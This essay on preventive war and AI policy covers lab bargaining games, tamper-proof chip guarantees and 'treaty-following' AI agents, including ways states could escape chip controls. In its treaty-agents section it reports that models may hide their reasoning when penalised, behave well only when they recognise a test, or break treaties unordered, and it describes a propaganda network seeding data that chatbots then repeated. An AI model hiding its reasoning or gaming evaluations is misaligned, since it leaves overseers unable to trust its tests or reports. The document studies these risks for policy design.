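In the laboratory games by Quek and by Abbink and colleagues, the declining player knew when its opponent would become stronger and by how much, which governments do not know. The results are therefore most useful when everyone already agrees that one side is about to pull ahead in AI. While governments still disagree about this, information should matter more than it did to the students in Quek's game.

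These games also had no inspectors. To test verification, researchers could let A secretly choose whether to become stronger and let B pay to find out. They could then compare games where B can stop the build-up in time with games where B can only watch it. If the theory is right, inspections should prevent many fights in the first group and few in the second.

Economic growth may matter as well as relative power. In another laboratory game about rivalry, Villeval and co-authors found that players fought most often when their economic prospects were declining and least often when they were improving. If AI makes both countries much richer, the weaker one may have less reason to fight even as it falls behind.

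Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, have registered plans for an experiment in which closer economic ties enlarge the prize but also speed up the power shift. The declining player can use sanctions to slow that shift. They expect moderate ties to make conflict most likely, because the rising player gains strength quickly while sanctions are still too weak to restrain it. With very close ties, they expect the threat of severe sanctions to keep the peace.

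## Whether hardware or AI systems could make a promise binding

In Quek's experiment, war was much rarer when a computer held player A to its first demand. States have no such enforcer, but some researchers think that engineers could build one. If a device carried out a deal whatever its owner later wanted, a weaker state would no longer have to trust a stronger one's future government. This would turn the commitment problem into an information problem, because the weaker state would only have to check that the device was real and that nobody could remove it.

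Two proposals from 2025 are meant to make promises binding. One would build enforcement into AI chips, and the other would have AI agents refuse orders that break a treaty. For either to work, a rival must be able to check the mechanism without learning secrets, and the stronger state must be unable to replace it or build a second system that it doesn't cover. The mechanism must also be in place before power shifts, and keep working once its owner's industry and science have outgrown everyone else's.

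### Burned boats and conditional promises

By 2020, researchers who study cooperation between AI systems had classified commitment devices in three ways. The first is whether a device is soft, changing what its owner gains or loses as a penalty clause does, or hard, removing options as an invading army does when it burns its boats so that it cannot retreat. The second is whether one party can use the device alone or everyone must consent. The third is whether the commitment is unconditional or depends on what someone else does.

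Conditional commitments are harder to construct than unconditional ones but can achieve more. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who could bind itself to cooperate only if the other did would make cooperation the other's best choice, whereas an unconditional promise to cooperate gives the other no reason to do the same. Some American states, for example, have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same.

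Reputation, trade sanctions and financial penalties are soft commitment devices, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them. Hardware is attractive because it could be a hard device and states could program conditions into it.

### A guard inside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all data and instructions going in and out.

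A guarantee processor could simply report what its chip had done. Suppose three devices contribute 2 × 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ operations to training a model. Their guarantee processors could add up the totals and sign a statement that training took fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design. Such statements could also supply the accounts of chip time that Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to check.

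The processor could also enforce a limit on training runs by blocking any operation that would take a run above it. The power to change the rules might belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states that must all sign any change. The chip could stop working unless its owner installed regular updates, for example every three months. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key, and could blow tiny fuses to destroy the chip.

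Petrie and colleagues describe an option between reporting and enforcement, which they call a binding commitment. The owner loads a rule onto its chips that it cannot remove for a fixed period, and others can verify that it has done so. Two states could take turns binding a few more of their chips, so that neither had to take a large risk first. They could also agree to renew their commitments early. If state A's commitment runs until December and A has promised to renew it in June, state B gets six months' warning if A doesn't renew.

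### Checking the guard

The design's greatest strength is secrecy. Coe and Vaynman found that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to plan an attack, but a guarantee processor would disclose only the statement both sides had agreed on. States could in theory get similar assurance from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the facts behind it. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that these proofs still require far too much computation for AI and that good security has to start in the hardware.

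B would still have to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could review an open design together. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs.

Inspectors would also watch the factories and take random devices apart. If they tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That would help against a state that wants to train a forbidden model, because it would need many compromised devices. But copying a powerful model out of the system might take only one, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of testing it.

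The proposal has also become less ambitious. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) aimed for a system that would make it technically impossible for any state to break the rules by itself. In the original vision, chips would enforce the rules without the authorities knowing where the chips were or what they were being used for. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect whether a user searching software for flaws means to repair or exploit them, and nobody can yet define a safe model precisely enough for a chip to check. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect that states would need occasional physical inspections and a register of each device's owner and location. These measures would bring back some of the intrusion that governments object to.

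### Guarantees of balance and guarantees of sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two guarantees that a leading state could make with these chips. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee would let a state pull ahead but assure others that it would not threaten their independence, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

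States could guarantee the balance of power by capping the computing power used in training or models' scores on capability tests. Caps on training are easier to verify, but a state with more chips could still improve its algorithms faster by using them to run AI researchers. Another option is to let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing by refusing to renew a licence. Aarne and Petrie compare this to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but without physical attacks. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly, but it would give a state falling behind some leverage.

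The leader, A, could also share its best model in a form that ran only on sealed chips. B could use the model privately but could not copy it or strip out its safeguards. This would make A more willing to hand over something it could not take back. The chips would have to allow that model permanently, because if they needed A's signature every three months, A could end the arrangement by withholding it.

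A sovereignty guarantee is harder to verify. Some technologies that threaten nuclear deterrents, such as very advanced missile defence, are easy to foresee. Others are not, and checking for those could mean monitoring a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie also consider weapons whose AI verifiably refuses to take part in offensive action, an idea they rank among their most speculative.

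Leading states would much prefer to guarantee sovereignty than a balance of power, because they could keep most of the benefits of being ahead. A lagging state has reason to refuse, because it would have far less power to object by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. It may prefer to use its present leverage to demand a balance-of-power guarantee. In Powell's terms, a balance-of-power guarantee makes the power shift smaller, while a sovereignty guarantee limits what the stronger state can take afterwards. Unlike the lagging state's own nuclear weapons, a sovereignty guarantee would depend on machines that the leading state controls.

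### Chips outside the scheme

A state that makes its own chips can leave the agreement by making unsealed ones. Suppose A has 10 million sealed chips and starts producing 2 million unsealed ones a year, each three times as powerful. After two years, the unsealed chips would have more total computing power than the sealed ones. States would also have to deal with existing chips and smuggled ones. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers.

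Aarne and Petrie accept that the scheme could not bind a chip-making state permanently, but argue that leaving would be gradual, which would give others time to react. No country has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, and states could deliberately keep it divided.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that a state would often gain too little by leaving the agreement. In a simplified version of their model, keeping the present balance is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the state that leaves first has a 75% chance of winning, leaving is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, before allowing for the risk of catastrophe. A risk above about 11% is then enough to keep both states in, which is close to the 10% they give for their own version. If leaving first brings a 95% chance of winning, the risk has to be above about 30%, so the agreement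 is weakest when a small head start would be decisive.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that chips that only report would probably make an agreement between two states more stable than chips that enforce its rules would. If state A breaks a reporting agreement and state B finds out, B can abandon it at once. But if rules lock both states' chips and A secretly finds a way around them, B's chips stay locked while A advances, and A can refuse to sign the update that would free them.

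The cryptographic flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 make this risk easier to imagine, because the chips would use digital signatures to recognise genuine updates. Even if designers chose post-quantum standards, B could not be sure that A had not privately discovered another flaw. Yet if the chips only report breaches, B still has to respond by itself and may be too weak to do so.

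### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) focus more on promises about conduct. They expect governments to hand much of their military, intelligence and economic work to AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision. They propose agents that would loyally follow a government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty.

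Part of their reason is that ordinary agents could make promises less believable. A loyal agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and might assume it had. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and agents would be less likely to do either.

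Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, and an officer tells an agent to probe a foreign grid for weaknesses. Before acting, the agent would write out its reasoning. It would find the relevant clause, consider whether probing could count as an attack, and look up earlier rulings if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the chance that probing would breach the treaty. If its estimate was 30% and the treaty allowed only 10%, the agent would refuse and might suggest an alternative.

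This goes beyond what a sealed chip can do, since an agent can consider a task's purpose. But *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an AI system can "reflect" on the law and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves describe evidence that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. They suggest that governments might not need to understand the reasoning if they could test the agents until both sides accepted the results. Testing would not be enough if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, and researchers have observed this too. Maas and Olasunkanmi thought the agents of 2025 were probably still too brittle and unreliable for the job.

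### Who interprets the treaty

Agents could interpret a treaty by the usual rules of international law, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They would read each term by its ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and consider how the parties had applied the treaty since agreeing to it. An agent's reading would guide its own conduct but would not bind other states.

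A treaty can often be read in more than one defensible way, and a government will want its agents to pick the reading that suits it. A government could also plant false evidence of how states had applied the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time.

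States could instead write a treaty with its own definitions, an authenticated record of later agreements, and a tribunal whose rulings the agents would have to follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases in advance, so that the agents faced fewer unforeseen ones. Human judges would then have final authority, but a powerful state could withdraw if their rulings drifted too far from what it wanted.

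Some terms could be enforced without interpretation. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent has to attach a mathematical proof to each action, and a small program carries out the action only if the proof is correct. An agent that books a trip, for example, has to prove that it is spending no more than 2,000, choosing hotels rated at least 7, and disclosing information only to the consulate. This works even if nobody trusts the agent, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A cap on training operations could take this form, but nobody has defined a ban on "coercion" that precisely.

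### Showing that the agents are the right ones

A rival would need evidence that the agents a government uses are the ones it tested. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest comparing a running model's weights with an approved copy. Agents might also have to connect to a certified server, which would check a random sample of their legal judgments against those of an independent agent. Governments would resist this on their most secret networks, so verification would probably rely on secure hardware much like the sealed chips.

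Even a perfect check would cover only the agents that inspectors knew about. A government could run others in a hidden data centre, or use a private company's agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi think that states would struggle to hide data centres, but a small one might be enough to run an existing model. A government could also divide a forbidden operation among several agents, giving each only a part that looked lawful.

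Developers also keep replacing their models, and a new model might not follow the treaty. A treaty could require agents that work on AI research to make their successors follow it too. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that this would mean giving the agents more access and authority than most governments would accept, and that a badly aligned agent could abuse those powers. Retraining a model is also far cheaper than building a chip factory, so without secure hardware, treaty-following agents would be easier to escape than controls built into chips.

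### What engineers have built

Some of the technology needed to make a promise binding already exists. Confidential computing, which encrypts data while a processor works on it, is on the market. In April 2025 it did not yet cover work spread across several AI chips, though Petrie and colleagues reported that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. Researchers have used confidential computing to build a prototype that tests a model without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test to the developer.

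*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, September 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. A lock like this could help keep a model from being stolen or misused, but it would not stop the owner from running a different model elsewhere.

The complete system exists only as a design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers ways to build it, from new chips to software changes on existing ones. An enclosure that can withstand a determined government is harder to make than a commercial security product, because chip companies design those products on tight deadlines and to resist weaker attackers.

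The evidence that AI agents could follow treaties comes mostly from tests of legal skill. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading contest in international law. The arguments received average to superior scores, and judges praised their organisation more than their analysis. This suggests that models can argue about treaties, but the same skill could help a model justify breaking one.

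### When the owner outgrows the device

A device makes a state's promise credible only as long as escaping the device would cost the state more than it would gain by breaking the promise. In the example based on Powell's model, state A could gain 2.2 next year by breaking the agreement that both states preferred, because force would get it 7.2 instead of 5. If A had to build new chip factories to escape the device, at a cost of 3, it would keep the agreement.

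Now suppose that AI makes A much stronger, which raises what it could gain by breaking the agreement, and also lets it build the factories for 1, which lowers what it would lose. If A could take everything without losses, breaking the agreement would be worth 5, and A would break it.

B therefore has to know how hard it will be for A to escape the commitment in ten years, using tools that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors can show that an enclosure resists today's attacks, but they cannot test it against future ones. The device turns part of the commitment problem into a question of fact, but B has to decide before some of the facts exist. Patell and Guest describe uncertainty about a later government's aims, and the device replaces this with uncertainty about that government's abilities.

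Treaty-following agents might make A's promise more binding in one respect, because if A's army and ministries came to depend on them, a leader who wanted to dominate B would find it harder to act without them. Aarne and Petrie observe that whoever controls the AI in a largely automated military controls the country. A's dependence on the agents would help B only if every new generation of them kept the treaty, including generations designed mainly by other AI systems.

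A balance-of-power guarantee avoids much of the difficulty because it only has to hold while the two states are close in power. If it works, A never becomes strong enough to escape it easily, and if it fails slowly, B has time to respond. But the states would have to install it before either got far ahead, and Petrie and colleagues warned in 2025 that the most secure versions could take several years to develop.

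Until then, governments could fit seals, sensors and cameras to the data centres they already have. These could let a rival see a breach while the two states were still evenly matched, though they would not stop a state from breaking its promise.
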